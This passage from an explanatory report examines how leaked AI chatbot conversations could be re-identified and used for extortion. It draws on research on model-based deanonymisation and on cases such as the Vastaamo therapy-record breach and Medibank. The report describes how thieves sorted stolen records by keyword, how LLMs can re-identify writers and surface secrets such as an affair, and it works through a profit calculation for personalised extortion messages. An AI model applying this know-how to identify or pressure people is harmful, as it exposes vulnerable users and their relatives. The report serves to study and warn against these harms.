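The high figures come from Hacker News users who link to their LinkedIn profiles. They are unusually easy to find because they have public careers and little wish to hide, and Lermen and colleagues warn that recall may be lower for ordinary users. Wen and Li searched all 1,250 of the real interviews and found 43 convincing matches, or 3.4%. Even that figure comes from professionals talking about their work, which often leaves a public trace. A conversation about a failing marriage can't be matched to a published paper, although it may contain many details that a relative would recognise.

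People are easier to identify when more of their text is available. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's posts about films into two sets and tried to match the sets. At 90% precision, recall was 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% for those who had mentioned at least ten. A years-long chat history should therefore be much easier to tie to a named person than a single conversation, though nobody has measured this on leaked logs.

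Someone who holds other conversations by the same person can compare them with the leaked one. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether a provider could identify registered customers who switched to a service that hides their names and IP addresses. Using WildChat, they tried to match anonymous conversations with earlier ones from known users. Their system correctly matched at least one conversation for up to about 10% of known users, while wrongly matching 10% of people who had no earlier chats on file. If the two groups were the same size, at least half of the people it matched would be wrong matches. The system did far better on coding sessions, at 50–75%, but that test had only about 30 known users.

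### Sorting stolen conversations

A stolen archive's size once protected most of the people in it, because someone reading one conversation a minute, day and night, would need almost two years to read a million.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, tested whether a model could pick out personal details from half a million emails. The emails came from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company whose internal mail became public after it collapsed. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's mail and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. It correctly reported that one trader was having an affair with a coworker, though they had not asked about affairs. He wrote to his wife about groceries and errands, and to the coworker about meeting in secret.

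Processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars at 2025 prices. Searching it for passwords and card numbers with cheaper models would have cost $60 to $100, but those models could not reliably spot the affair. The experiment doesn't show how many secrets the better model missed, because nobody has a complete list of the secrets in Enron's mail.

Criminals already sort stolen company files with AI. FulcrumSec, an extortion group that appeared around September 2025, uses it to find material that will put more pressure on victims, according to Lawfare. AI can also help criminals search files in languages they don't read. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* gives the example of a Russian-speaking criminal who would not recognise a Turkish invoice but could ask a model to find it. Another gang, TITAN, advertises a system that sorts 700 gigabytes of stolen data an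 hour (Cyber Security News' *Ransomware Gang Claims AI Can Analyze 700GB of Stolen Data Every Hour*, 2026), but the only evidence for that speed is the gang's own claim.

These reports concern files stolen from companies, and none describes criminals searching chatbot conversations for blackmail material. But it is reasonable to expect that they could, since searching chat logs for evidence of an affair is much like searching emails for it.

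Sorting also makes re-identification affordable. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, trying to identify a million writers would cost at least a million dollars. A thief who had already picked out the 500 most damaging conversations could try to identify their writers for at most $2,000, though many of those attempts would fail.

### What removing names achieves

Companies often remove names before sharing conversations, as with the de-identified ChatGPT logs produced in *New York Times v. OpenAI*. Redaction software usually searches for fixed patterns, such as email addresses and card numbers, and uses a second program to recognise the names of people, places and organisations. These programs can miss a name or address in an unusual format. In *RAT-Bench* (2026), a comparison of anonymisation tools, every tool also missed many indirect identifiers, which are details that identify someone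 only in combination. In *Chatbot Confessions*, experts checked by hand and found that language models also miss identifying details.

Wen and Li measured how much redaction helps prevent an AI agent from identifying people. They altered the text of 143 of their imitation interviews in several ways, then had the agent try to identify the person in each, using 12 combinations of model and settings.

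| Change to the text | Average share of people identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Names of people, places and organisations masked | 62% |
| Names masked and the text paraphrased | 46% |
| Revealing phrases removed by a model trained on earlier attacks | 35% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34% |

After names were masked, at least one of the 12 still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. Wen and Li had chosen interviews that at least one of the 12 could identify before masking, so the 85% does not apply to redacted conversations in general. Masking names protected only about one in seven of these already identifiable people. A phrase describing someone's role, project and dates may contain no name for the software to mask.

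Stronger editing works better but damages the text. Replacing true details with false ones would make a saved conversation about someone's medication useless or even dangerous to them. It also sometimes fails, because some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still gave the right name. Disguising the writing style made almost no difference in tests by Pham and colleagues, whose system relied mainly on what the conversations were about.

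Wen and Li also instructed the models not to identify anyone, which cut the average to 22%. The instruction might stop a model from naming someone during ordinary work, but a thief would leave it out.

Removing names is worth doing, although it does not make a long, detailed conversation anonymous. It keeps a casual reader from identifying the user and a simple name search from finding a known person. It may also be enough to protect someone who has said little and has no public profile.

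### Partners, relatives and strangers

Carlini and colleagues' model was trained on the Enron trader's mailbox, which included information about his wife and lover. Chatbot users expose other people in the same way when they ask about a husband's drinking or a sister's diagnosis. Once a reader knows who the user is, "my husband" usually identifies him too, even if the conversation never names him. Redaction software could hide the relationship only by removing words that the conversation needs to make sense. The husband may never have used a chatbot, and he can't delete the conversation because it isn't in an account of his.

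Mistaken identifications can harm people who are not in the conversation. The agent in the Hacker News test gave the wrong name for 25 of the 338 users. Wen and Li found that when a model had the right name in its search results but failed to choose it, it named another specific person in 82% of cases. An extortionist who trusted such a guess could threaten the wrong person.

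## The Vastaamo psychotherapy breach

In October 2020 an extortionist emailed thousands of patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, and threatened to publish their therapy records unless they paid him. The database he had stolen contained their names and contact details, so he did not have to work out who they were. Finnish courts have convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki, a Finnish hacker, of the theft and the extortion, but he denies both. The case includes every step from a stored record to a harmed person, and the trial court examined how each step happened.

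### An open database

Vastaamo opened in 2008 and treated adults and children. It had nearly 50,000 clients over its lifetime, who made about 600,000 visits, according to the District Court of Länsi-Uusimaa's judgment, *Tuomio R23 3965* (2024). Public bodies, insurers, pension institutions and private companies paid for some of the treatment. By 2020 the company had 25 locations and about 400 psychotherapists, according to TechTarget's *Vastaamo hacking suspect arrested in France*. Some clients sought help for stress at work or trouble in a relationship, and others for suicidal thoughts.

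The therapists wrote up their sessions in a patient database that Vastaamo had built itself with MySQL database software. Some entries recorded only that a visit had taken place, while others described the patient's condition and treatment plan in detail. The database ran on a rented server, first in Germany and from early 2018 in a data centre in Pori, Finland.

Therapists used the system over the internet, so it had to be online, but it should have kept everyone else out. The court found that outsiders could get into the database without a password from at least 26 November 2017 to 13 March 2019.

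The thief found the database with a program that scanned the whole internet for poorly protected servers. Vastaamo's records show a first contact on the evening of 25 November 2018. Early the next morning, someone connected to the database for just under four minutes, long enough to copy it.

Kivimäki's defence argued that nobody had needed a password, that Vastaamo had not been a particular target, and that he could not have known what a scan would turn up. The district court held that none of this affected his guilt. The second and third points are still a warning to anyone else who stores intimate records, including companion app providers. A thief can find an unlocked database by scanning, without looking for intimate records, and decide what to do with the data after seeing it.

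The court found that Vastaamo learned of the theft on 28 September 2020, 22 months after it happened. The company's server was open until March 2019, more than three months after the thief took his copy.

### From the company to its patients

The extortionist first wrote to Vastaamo's chief executive and two of its system architects. On 30 September, after the company replied, he demanded 40 bitcoin, then worth about €366,000, and threatened to publish the patients' records if it did not pay. Vastaamo refused and went to the police the same day.

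Finland's National Bureau of Investigation then took over the correspondence, posing as the company. On 7 October the extortionist sent parts of the database and individual patients' records to prove that he had the database. He also sent advice on how to buy bitcoin. The police sent him 0.1 bitcoin to trace where it went.

On 21 October, under the name ransom_man, he publicly announced the theft on a discussion board on Tor, a network that hides the locations of websites and their visitors. He posted the records of 100 patients on his own Tor site and promised to add 100 more every day until Vastaamo paid. The next day he added another 100. He also posted the chief executive's home address.

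He had chosen some of his targets deliberately. Someone using his server had split the database into one text file per patient and searched the files for the beginnings of Finnish words, including those for "member of parliament", "politics", "famous" and "paedophile", and for the internet address of the Finnish police. Other searches concerned Kivimäki, people close to him or the area where he had lived. Ransom_man then posted the email addresses of police officers who had been patients.

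He could sort the files with a keyword search, without a language model, because therapy records are already about sensitive matters and he was looking for people whose jobs would make the records more damaging.

On 23 October he meant to upload another 100 records, but the file he put online contained the whole home folder of the server's administrator, including the patient database. The file stayed available for an hour and 41 minutes. The police and a security company each downloaded part of it, but neither got the complete database because Tor is slow. The district court concluded that anyone else was unlikely to have obtained it either. The court still treated the records of about 33,000 people as published, because he had put them where strangers could download them.

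On 24 October he emailed his demand to nearly 28,000 patients. He told each patient to pay €200 in bitcoin within 24 hours, or €500 within three days. Every email contained a different bitcoin address, so he could tell who had paid. This was *direct extortion*, meaning a demand for money from the people in the records instead of from the organisation that lost the records. Twenty people paid, which would have earned him between €4,000 and €10,000.

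According to the judgment, the extortionist released records on 21, 22 and 23 October, before he demanded money from patients. He was asking them to pay him to hold back records that he had already briefly put online the day before. Paying could not have undone this, and patients could not know whether anyone had copied their records. Some accounts give a different order of events. The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* reports that the records went online after many patients refused to pay.

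### How many people it affected

News reports use several figures for the number of victims, and they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Nearly 50,000 | Vastaamo's clients over the company's lifetime |
| About 33,000 | People whose records were in the stolen database |
| Nearly 28,000 | Email addresses that received a demand |
| About 23,000–25,000 | People who reported the crime to the police, or reports received |
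| 20,765 | Counts of extorting patients: 20,745 attempted and 20 completed |
| 9,231 | Counts of spreading private information |
| About 6,500 | Victims who told the court that they joined the prosecution |

The figure of 24,000 has caused the most confusion. The Record describes it as the number of people who reported receiving an extortion demand, while SecurityWeek describes it as the number who filed criminal complaints. Police figures support SecurityWeek. Early in the investigation, the National Bureau of Investigation had received 25,000 crime reports, according to News Now Finland's *Vastaamo hacking and blackmail*. By the summer of 2023 it had identified about 33,000 victims, according to Victim Support Finland. About 10,000 of them had not reported the crime, so roughly 23,000 had. Some of those may have gone to the police because their records were in the database, whether or not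 they had received an email. The best figure for the extortion demands is the court's, nearly 28,000 addresses.

The number of criminal counts understates the number of people affected. Only 9,231 counts concern the publication of records, although the court found that about 33,000 people's records had been published.

### The evidence against Kivimäki

The home folder uploaded by mistake gave investigators their first good lead. It contained details of the administrator's login key and a London internet address from which someone had connected to the server. From there the police traced a network of rented servers in Finland and Germany. They found a backup of the server used for the extortion on one of them, with a history of the commands typed into it.

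The district court found that the London address belonged to a flat where Kivimäki was living at the time. It also compared the commands with posts he admitted writing on a Finnish discussion board under the name Spamclan. At 22:48 on 22 October, for example, someone on the extortionist's server searched the records for the police's internet address. Two minutes later, Spamclan wrote that a list of police officers among Vastaamo's clients had just appeared.

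The police also followed their 0.1 bitcoin. According to their analyst, the extortionist exchanged it for Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom, moved it through an account at the exchange Binance, changed it back into bitcoin and sent it to Kivimäki's bank account. An expert for the defence agreed with much of this analysis but thought the money's final destination was uncertain. The court thought it very likely that the money had reached Kivimäki.

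Kivimäki did not dispute that the crimes had happened, but said somebody else had committed them. He said several people shared the servers and login keys, and that he had looked at the extortionist's server mostly out of curiosity. He pointed out that someone had connected from an address in Spain while the key was in use. The court found that he had links to that address too, but it could not establish how anyone had used it.

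The court concluded that the evidence as a whole proved his guilt, though no single piece did. It also noted that his story had changed as the prosecution presented its evidence.

### Convictions, appeals and a wanted notice

French police arrested Kivimäki in February 2023 near Paris, where he was living under a false identity, and France handed him over to Finland. On 30 April 2024, the district court convicted him on every count: an aggravated data breach, the attempted aggravated extortion of Vastaamo, 20,765 counts of extorting or trying to extort patients, and 9,231 counts of spreading private information. It sentenced him to six years and three months, out of a maximum of seven years.

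In setting the sentence, the court treated the 20 completed extortions, those in which the victim paid, as legally the most serious crime, and said that they alone would have justified three and a half years. It added that the publication and the thousands of extortion attempts that ended without payment had been worse for the victims.

Both sides appealed the sentence. During the appeal, prosecutors charged a second man, who lived in Estonia, with helping in the attempt to extort the company. They said he had used the same group of servers, according to MTV Uutiset, a Finnish news service. Kivimäki's lawyers argued that this should weigh heavily in his favour.

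The Helsinki Court of Appeal released Kivimäki in September 2025, partly because he had already been in custody for so long, according to The Record's *Hacker convicted of extorting 20,000 psychotherapy victims walks free during appeal*. On 26 February 2026, the court upheld all the convictions and raised the sentence to six years and 11 months. It considered the maximum sentence justified but took off one month because he had reached compensation agreements with some of the victims.

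On 13 July 2026 Finland's Supreme Court refused to hear Kivimäki's case, which made his sentence final. Police announced the same day that he was wanted, according to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026). His lawyer, Peter Jaari, believed he was abroad. He appears to still be at large as of December 2026, with no apparent reports of his capture.

He may have about ten months left to serve. Finnish law treats him as a first-time prisoner because his earlier convictions are old, so he has to spend only half his sentence in prison, and he has already served about two years and seven months, according to MTV Uutiset.

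One of the earlier convictions involved *swatting*, a false emergency call meant to send armed police to someone's home. MTV Uutiset reported that in 2014, when Kivimäki was under 18, he made such calls to the American authorities or got someone else to make them, and special police units went to the homes of the people named. He had already done this to strangers when he held the therapy records and contact details of 33,000 people, but nothing in the Vastaamo judgment suggests that he used the records for swatting.

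### Bankruptcy and compensation

Vastaamo went into liquidation on 28 January 2021, and a Helsinki court declared it bankrupt on 15 February, less than four months after the emails to patients. Its bankruptcy estate took part in Kivimäki's trial as one of his victims.

Vastaamo went bankrupt, which makes it a poor source of compensation for its patients, and Kivimäki, the convicted hacker, may not be much better. The district court separated the patients' compensation claims from the criminal trial, to be heard in civil proceedings. During the trial, Kivimäki's lawyer began negotiating conditional settlements with thousands of patients. The court was not sure how far this was Kivimäki's own idea, but still reduced his sentence by about four months for it. The court granted this reduction before it was clear what the settlements would be worth to the patients, and the number of agreements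 doesn't show how much money anyone received.

The appeal was still under way in 2025, five years after the emails. Patients who had already submitted a statement and a claim did not need to submit them again, according to Victim Support Finland's *Vastaamo Case from the Victim Perspective*. Those who wanted a lawyer had to find out in advance who would pay for one.

### What happened to the patients

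The district court found that publishing the records had caused great suffering and that the extortionist had exploited people who were already vulnerable. It also treated the emails as threats of a crime that would endanger the patients' lives or health. Its findings do not show how many patients became ill, stopped treatment or recovered quickly, because a criminal court does not need to measure this to reach a verdict.

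The gravest reports concern suicide. Jenni Raiskio, a lawyer for some 1,500 of the victims, told the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat in March 2024 that at least a few victims had died by suicide, according to Newsday. Her account deserves attention because she was in contact with many of the people affected, but it can't establish how many deaths the breach caused. Some of Vastaamo's patients were having suicidal thoughts before the theft, and in a group of 33,000 people, some would probably have died by suicide even without it. Estimating how many deaths the breach caused would require comparing the patients with similar people whose records weren't stolen.

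The distress seems to have lasted. In September 2025, victims' lawyers told journalists that their clients were still suffering, The Record reported. Many of the patients were children or people in treatment for severe trauma. The lawyers' clients had sought legal help, so they may have been more badly affected than other victims.

*Cybersecurity*, a review of security in digital mental health, lists anxiety, insomnia, paranoia, substance abuse and suicidal behaviour among the possible effects of a cyberattack. Studies of people affected by computer crime have found anger, fear, isolation and embarrassment, and victims of identity theft after a data breach have described feeling violated, betrayed and powerless. These findings make the distress that Vastaamo patients reported more believable, but they come from victims of other crimes, so they can't show how common each reaction was among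 people whose therapy records leaked.

The review also describes a danger for people who named an abuser in therapy, since the abuser may learn what they said. Relatives can be affected too, for example if the file lists them as emergency contacts. Publication can harm these people even if no one pays and the only reader is someone who knows the patient.

The breach probably also reduced trust in treatment, which is particularly damaging because therapy depends on patients saying things they would not say elsewhere. A patient who has been blackmailed with their own file has good reason to tell the next therapist less, or to ask them not to write things down. Other Finns who followed the news could reasonably have drawn the same conclusion, even if they had never been to Vastaamo. Neither the verdict nor the lawyers' statements show how many of them did.

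### How far the case applies to AI providers

A similar theft could happen to an AI company in much the same way. Like Vastaamo, the chatbot app Chat & Ask AI left its users' conversations open through a basic mistake. Small app makers resemble Vastaamo more than OpenAI or Google do, because they hold very intimate records without a large company's security staff. Chat & Ask AI's database covered more than 25 million users, about 750 times as many people as Vastaamo's, although most of them had written little.

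Stolen chats would stay dangerous for as long as stolen therapy notes. The thief's copy of the Vastaamo database was nearly two years old when he emailed the patients. If Vastaamo had deleted a former patient's file in 2019, the thief would still have had it. Likewise, a chatbot user who deletes a conversation after a theft does not remove it from the thief's copy.

The clearest difference between the two cases is that Vastaamo knew its patients' names, whereas a chatbot account may be under a false one. But the extortionist needed only a working email address to send his demand, and AI companies usually have one for each account. A false name would protect the user mainly after the demand was sent, by making it harder for an extortionist to identify the spouse or employer to show the conversation to. If the stolen text came without account details, as most of the transcripts taken from Notion's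 supplier did, an extortionist would have no address to write to unless the text contained one.

Being a Vastaamo patient was itself private information. When ransom_man posted the police officers' email addresses, he revealed that they had been in therapy without publishing their notes. A list of ChatGPT users would reveal almost nothing about them, since hundreds of millions of people have accounts. A user list from an app for abuse survivors or people with an addiction would be much closer to Vastaamo's patient list in what it revealed.

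A chat history contains more harmless material than a therapy file, but it can also reveal more about a person's problems. Some Vastaamo patients' files recorded little more than the dates of their visits, whereas someone who had discussed the same problems with a chatbot would have left a full transcript. An extortionist would not necessarily have to read it. The Vastaamo extortionist threatened everyone by email with the release of their records, and the patients already knew what they had told their therapists, just as chatbot users would know what they had typed.

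A leak from a large AI provider would be harder to investigate than the Vastaamo breach. Most of Vastaamo's patients were Finns living in Finland, and the number of crime reports still slowed the police. Because the extortionist had acted from London, Finnish prosecutors asked a British counterpart whether the demands were crimes under English law, and needed a special order before they could bring charges over some of the foreign patients. A popular chatbot has users in nearly every country, so investigators would face similar legal questions for most victims.

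## Extortion after breaches of health and intimate records

Vastaamo's extortionist demanded money from the company, published records to increase the pressure, and then emailed the patients. Other criminals who steal health records also often begin by demanding money from the organization they stole from, but many never ask patients for money. Once the data is public, people who had no part in the theft can use it to make their own demands, sometimes years later.

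### Demands on the organisation

Medibank, one of Australia's largest health insurers, lost data on about 9.7 million current and former customers in 2022. The Australian Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, set out how it believes this happened in a court filing, the *AIC v Medibank Private Limited concise statement* (2024). A contractor had saved his Medibank passwords in his work browser, which copied them to his personal computer when he signed in to the browser there. Malware on that computer stole the passwords in August. The thief could then log in to Medibank's network from outside because the network did not require a second login check.

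Medibank's security software raised alerts that month, but nobody followed them up properly. By mid-October the thief had taken about 520 gigabytes of data, including names, addresses, diagnosis codes and treatment dates. Medibank didn't realise until at least 16 October that customer data had been stolen. On 19 October the thief sent it a sample of the data.

The thieves demanded $10 million from Medibank. In a post quoted by InQld's *Data thieves reveal they demanded $1US per customer as ransom* (2022), they offered to accept $9.7 million, or one US dollar per customer. Medibank refused to pay, and the thieves released data in stages between 9 November and 1 December. They labelled the first files "good-list" and "naughty-list" and later added a file on abortions. Other leaked records concerned HIV and drug abuse treatment, according to DW's *Australia*.

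An insurer's claims data is easier to sort this way than a chat log because each claim has a code for the diagnosis or procedure.

The Australian Federal Police traced the thieves to Russia, according to the Queensland Government's *Medibank Private cyber incident*. The regulator's case against Medibank was still pending in October 2025, according to Clayton Utz's *Landmark privacy penalty*.

Thieves sometimes take months to carry out their threats. A group attacked the Australian company Medlab Pathology in February 2022 and demanded a ransom. The health and personal details of more than 223,000 people appeared online four months later, according to Michael West Media's *Landmark $5.8m penalty over health data cyber attack* (2025).

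The organisation may also face lawsuits before it knows what data was stolen. Nutex Health, an American hospital operator, disclosed a cyberattack on 24 August 2026 and said a week later that criminals were threatening to publish its data. By then someone had filed a class action, although Nutex was still working out how much the thieves had taken (Greig, 2026, *Healthcare facilities operator Nutex says patient, employee data stolen in August incident*).

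### Samples as proof and pressure

A sample proves that the thief has at least some of the data. It also harms the people whose data it contains, whether or not the organisation later pays.

In February 2023 BlackCat, a Russian ransomware group, broke into a medical practice belonging to Lehigh Valley Health Network, a Pennsylvania hospital group. Ransomware groups lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. BlackCat took data on at least 134,000 people, according to The Record, including nude photographs of cancer patients that staff had taken for their treatment.

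Lehigh Valley Health Network refused to pay a ransom of more than $5 million. The ransomware group BlackCat then posted screenshots of patients' diagnoses and nude images of three women with breast cancer, according to Campus Safety's *Lehigh Valley Health Network to Pay $65 Million* (2024). The photographs were clinical records, and the patients had no choice about who took them or where the hospital stored them.

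Patients sued Lehigh Valley Health Network in March 2023, and the hospital group agreed to pay $65 million the following year. A judge approved the settlement in November 2024 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Judge OKs $65M settlement over Lehigh Valley Health Network hack*). Insurance Journal (2024) reported that payments ranged from $50 to $70,000 per person, with the most going to people whose nude photographs BlackCat had published.

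Accounts differ on how many patients had photographs stolen. An early court filing put the number at up to 2,760, according to WHYY's *Cybercriminals stole sensitive photos of nearly 3K patients in LVHN data breach*. Campus Safety later reported that the attack reached the medical records of just over 600 patients. The settlement reserved 80% of the money, or $52 million, for people whose nude photographs had appeared online. At $70,000 each, that would cover about 740 people before any legal fees, so BlackCat probably published photographs of hundreds of patients.

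Samples are less useful for judging how much data a thief has. In July 2026 a group called LeakNet published screenshots that it said came from NYC Health + Hospitals, New York City's public hospital system. Some appeared to show mental-health diagnoses and HIV records. LeakNet claimed to have data on more than 12 million people, while the hospital system had confirmed a breach affecting at least 1.8 million, according to SC Media's *Data extortion group claims 12 million patient records stolen* (2026). A few screenshots, even if genuine, are consistent with either number, and the group had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

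### Demands on patients

Cosmetic-surgery clinics hold photographs that patients may be especially anxious to keep private. In 2017 a group calling itself Tsar Team stole records from Grožio Chirurgija, a clinic in Lithuania with patients in more than 60 countries. The group demanded money from the clinic and from patients, asking patients for between €50 and €2,000 depending on how sensitive their records were. It then published more than 25,000 private photographs, including nude ones. Lithuanian police said dozens of patients had reported blackmail.

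The FBI warned in October 2023 that criminals were targeting plastic surgeons and their patients in the United States. The criminals stole patient records, looked up the patients on social media to learn more about them, and then demanded money from both surgeons and patients. To increase the pressure, they sent the material to patients' friends, relatives or colleagues, or put it on a public website and offered to remove it for a fee.

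A thief who identified the user behind a stolen chat log could search social media for the user's spouse or colleagues in the same way.

#### The emails to LifeStance patients

On 2 December 2026, an extortion group called Redwire emailed patients of LifeStance Health, a large American provider of therapy and psychiatry. The emails linked to a website where the group had published patients' data. Redwire told patients it had asked LifeStance for money to keep the files private and that the company had not paid, according to IntelFusions' *Redwire emails LifeStance patients a link to stolen data* (2026).

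Redwire does not appear to have asked the patients it emailed for money, so this was not direct extortion. The emails may have been meant to make patients complain to LifeStance, or to warn other companies against refusing to pay. Either way, patients learned from a criminal that their details were online.

LifeStance Health (2026) announced the next day that the incident involved an outside vendor. According to SafeinAI's *LifeStance Health patients* (2026), the company told patients in a notice that the vendor handled "patient engagement" and had no access to electronic health records. The company said the stolen data appeared to include names, phone numbers and email addresses, and other "limited data elements" that it was still assessing.

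The published files include insurance carriers, healthcare providers and appointment dates as well as contact details, according to *LifeStance Data Breach*, an entry on Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their email address has been leaked. The entry counts 1.7 million email addresses belonging to patients and staff. This supports much of Redwire's description of the files, though the group's figure of about 2.1 million patient records may count some people more than once.

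The files also included hundreds of thousands of survey responses and patient reviews, and thousands of support tickets. Some of these contained sensitive personal information. The therapists' notes may well be safe, as LifeStance says, but patients can reveal a lot about their treatment when they answer a survey or complain about an appointment. Similarly, a chatbot user who writes to customer support about a distressing conversation may describe it in the message.

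### Reuse by other criminals

The breach of Ashley Madison, a dating website for people seeking affairs, shows that stolen data can stay useful to extortionists long after it is published. In July 2015 hackers calling themselves the Impact Team threatened to publish its customers' data unless the owner, Avid Life Media, shut the site down. They did not ask for money. The company kept the site open, and in August the hackers published data from about 36 million accounts, including email addresses, sexual preferences and billing details.

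Anyone could then download the data, and people with no known connection to the hackers began sending demands. One email, published by the security journalist Brian Krebs, asked for about one bitcoin, then worth roughly $225, to keep the recipient's account secret from their spouse. Later that month, Toronto police confirmed that criminals were extorting users and said they had received two unconfirmed reports of suicides linked to the leak.

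The demands were still arriving five years later. In early 2020 the email-security company Vade Secure found messages that asked for about $1,000 in bitcoin and quoted details from the recipient's stolen account. The original hackers no longer controlled the data, so they could not have prevented this.

Some people in the Ashley Madison files may never have used the site. The company did not check that new users owned the email addresses they gave, so someone could have signed up with a colleague's address as a joke. Others had paid the company to delete their profiles, but it kept some of their information for up to a year afterwards.

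Have I Been Pwned treats the Ashley Madison and LifeStance breaches as "sensitive", so only the verified owner of an email address can check whether it is in one of them. This stops a suspicious spouse or employer from looking someone up through the service, but not from searching a copy of the breached files.

### What extortion earns

Demands on organisations can look small when divided by the number of people in the data.

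| Who received the demand | Amount | People in the stolen data | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medibank | $9.7 million, after the discount | 9.7 million | $1 |
| Vastaamo | About €366,000 | About 33,000 | About €11 |
| Lehigh Valley Health Network | More than $5 million | At least 134,000 | At least about $37 |
| Each Vastaamo patient | €200, rising to €500 | One | €200–500 |

The Vastaamo extortionist demanded at least 18 times as much from each patient as he had demanded per patient from the company. But hardly any patients paid, so he received far less than he had demanded from the company.

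The extortionist made 20,745 failed attempts to extort patients, which at €200 each come to €4,149,000. His 20 completed extortions brought in at least €4,000. That minimum is about €1 for every €1,000 he demanded from patients, and about 1% of what he had demanded from Vastaamo. This helps explain why extortionists usually start with the organisation.

At least 20 people paid. The true number may be higher, because prosecutors need evidence of a payment and usually an identifiable victim, and someone who paid to keep their therapy secret had good reason not to tell the police. Nearly 28,000 email addresses received a demand, and more than 7,000 of those don't appear in the counts. However, bitcoin payments are public. If investigators recovered every payment address the extortionist used, they could have found payments that nobody reported, and 20 may be close to the true number.

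#### How cheaper messages could change the sum

An extortionist makes money from a message if the chance of payment, multiplied by the amount, is greater than the cost of sending it:

profit per message = (chance of payment × amount demanded) − cost

If 20 of the nearly 28,000 people emailed by Vastaamo's extortionist paid €200 each, he earned about €0.14 per email. At that rate, it was worth sending everyone the same threat but not spending time on each patient.

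If a criminal spends five minutes reading someone's file and writing a personal threat, and values his time at €20 an hour, each message costs him about €1.67. To break even, he would need at least one in 120 recipients to pay €200. After the Vastaamo breach, about one in 1,400 recipients paid. If a language model could do the same work for one cent, he would break even with one payment per 20,000 messages.

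The same calculation works for chatbot users. A thief might steal a million people's conversations, with their email addresses, and find 20,000 users with something damaging in their history. At Vastaamo's payment rate, about 14 of them would pay a total of roughly €2,900. If messages quoting the users' own words persuaded one in 100 to pay, the thief would receive €40,000. The thief could also set a different price for each person, as Tsar Team did, and demand more from people who had mentioned a high salary or a public job.

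These rates are invented, and it is unclear how much a personal message would raise the chance of payment. It might frighten people more than a mass email would, but it could also give them more reason to go to the police. The calculation also leaves out the risk of prison and the cost of moving the money without getting caught.

### Whether paying prevents publication

Medibank's chief executive, David Koczkar, said experts had told the company that paying had only a "limited chance" of preventing publication, according to Macau Daily Times. He had an interest in defending the decision not to pay, but police and later victims have found good evidence for his view.

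In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency and its foreign partners seized the servers of LockBit, then one of the most active ransomware groups, and found data belonging to victims who had already paid. This is unusually direct evidence that paying does not guarantee deletion, because it comes from the group's own files instead of statements by the group or its victims.

BlackCat, the group that attacked Lehigh Valley, also attacked the American health-payments company Change Healthcare in 2024. The company's owner, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million. A second group, RansomHub, then said it had the data, demanded another payment and posted screenshots of patient information. The attackers are often not the people who run the ransomware group, so a promise from either may not bind the other.

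In December 2024, a thief stole records of students and teachers from the education software company PowerSchool. The company paid a ransom, but in May 2025 someone used data from the same theft to demand money from individual school districts.

These cases show that paying can fail, but not how often. Failures are easier to find, because the public may never hear about a theft if the gang keeps its promise. Established gangs have a commercial reason to keep their word, since companies would otherwise stop paying them. That reason is weaker for an anonymous criminal who emails thousands of individuals, because the victims have no way to tell each other whether he kept his promise.

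Refusing did not protect patients either. Thieves published the data after Medibank and Lehigh Valley refused to pay, and Redwire says it did the same with LifeStance. Refusing was also expensive for Lehigh Valley, whose settlement was about 13 times the smallest possible figure for the ransom. Carter Groome, the head of a healthcare cybersecurity firm, told CNN (2024) that other organisations might conclude from this that they should pay $5 million or $10 million to avoid a class action. But they would be paying for a promise they could not check, and patients could still sue over the theft.

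An organisation at least has one demand to consider, whereas an individual who pays may get another from the same person or from someone else with a copy of the records. Paying also shows that the victim is frightened enough to do so.

### Bluff emails and stolen AI conversations

Many extortion emails threaten to release material the sender does not have. A typical sender claims to have hacked the recipient's camera and recorded them watching pornography, and threatens to send the video to their family unless they pay in bitcoin. He may include one of their old passwords or a photograph of their house. According to Stone's *Bitcoin Sextortion Email* (2026), the password usually comes from an unrelated data breach and the photograph from an online map.

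Few recipients seem to pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, checked five bitcoin addresses from such emails in 2018 and found that only one had received any money. That is a tiny sample, and a sender can use many addresses. The emails cost so little to send that very few payments can sustain the scheme.

The US Federal Trade Commission advises recipients not to pay, to delete the message, to change any password in it and to report it. Stone recommends saving a copy first, which is sensible because a recipient may not be able to tell at first whether the threat is real. If it is, the police will want the message and the payment address. SafeinAI gives LifeStance patients similar advice and also tells them not to click the link. Patients can use Have I Been Pwned to check whether they are in the files without opening a criminal's website.

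An extortion message that quotes the victim's old password does not show that the sender has the victim's private conversations. A sentence from one of those conversations is much better evidence, although the sender could have found it in a shared link or on a partner's computer without breaking into an AI company. The sender may have the records even if he quotes nothing, since a thief may send every victim the same short message.

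As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of a criminal extorting chatbot users with conversations stolen from an AI provider. Some victims may have paid without telling anyone. Cases may also still emerge, because criminals have had the chat transcripts from Notion's supplier for less than two months, and Vastaamo's patients received extortion emails almost two years after their records were stolen.

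An extortionist can email someone a threat to release their AI conversations without having stolen them. Many people have told a chatbot something they would not want their family to read, so a sender who claimed that someone's chat history contained a secret would often be right, even if he had never seen it. After a well-publicised breach at a large provider, users would find such an email even harder to dismiss, including those whose conversations had not been taken.

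## Physical danger after a leak

A leaked record can lead to violence if it shows someone dangerous where a person lives, what they own, whom they have left, or something others would punish them for. A conversation log may contain all four. The logs that 302.ai left open included home addresses, and some of the exposed Claude chats reportedly contained the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. A woman who asks a chatbot how to leave a violent husband may say where she plans to stay and when.

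No well-known case of assault, stalking or swatting began with a leaked AI conversation. Nobody seems to have searched police or court records for one, and victims often never learn how an attacker chose them, so such cases may exist. The closest evidence comes from leaks of medical, dating, tax and customer records.

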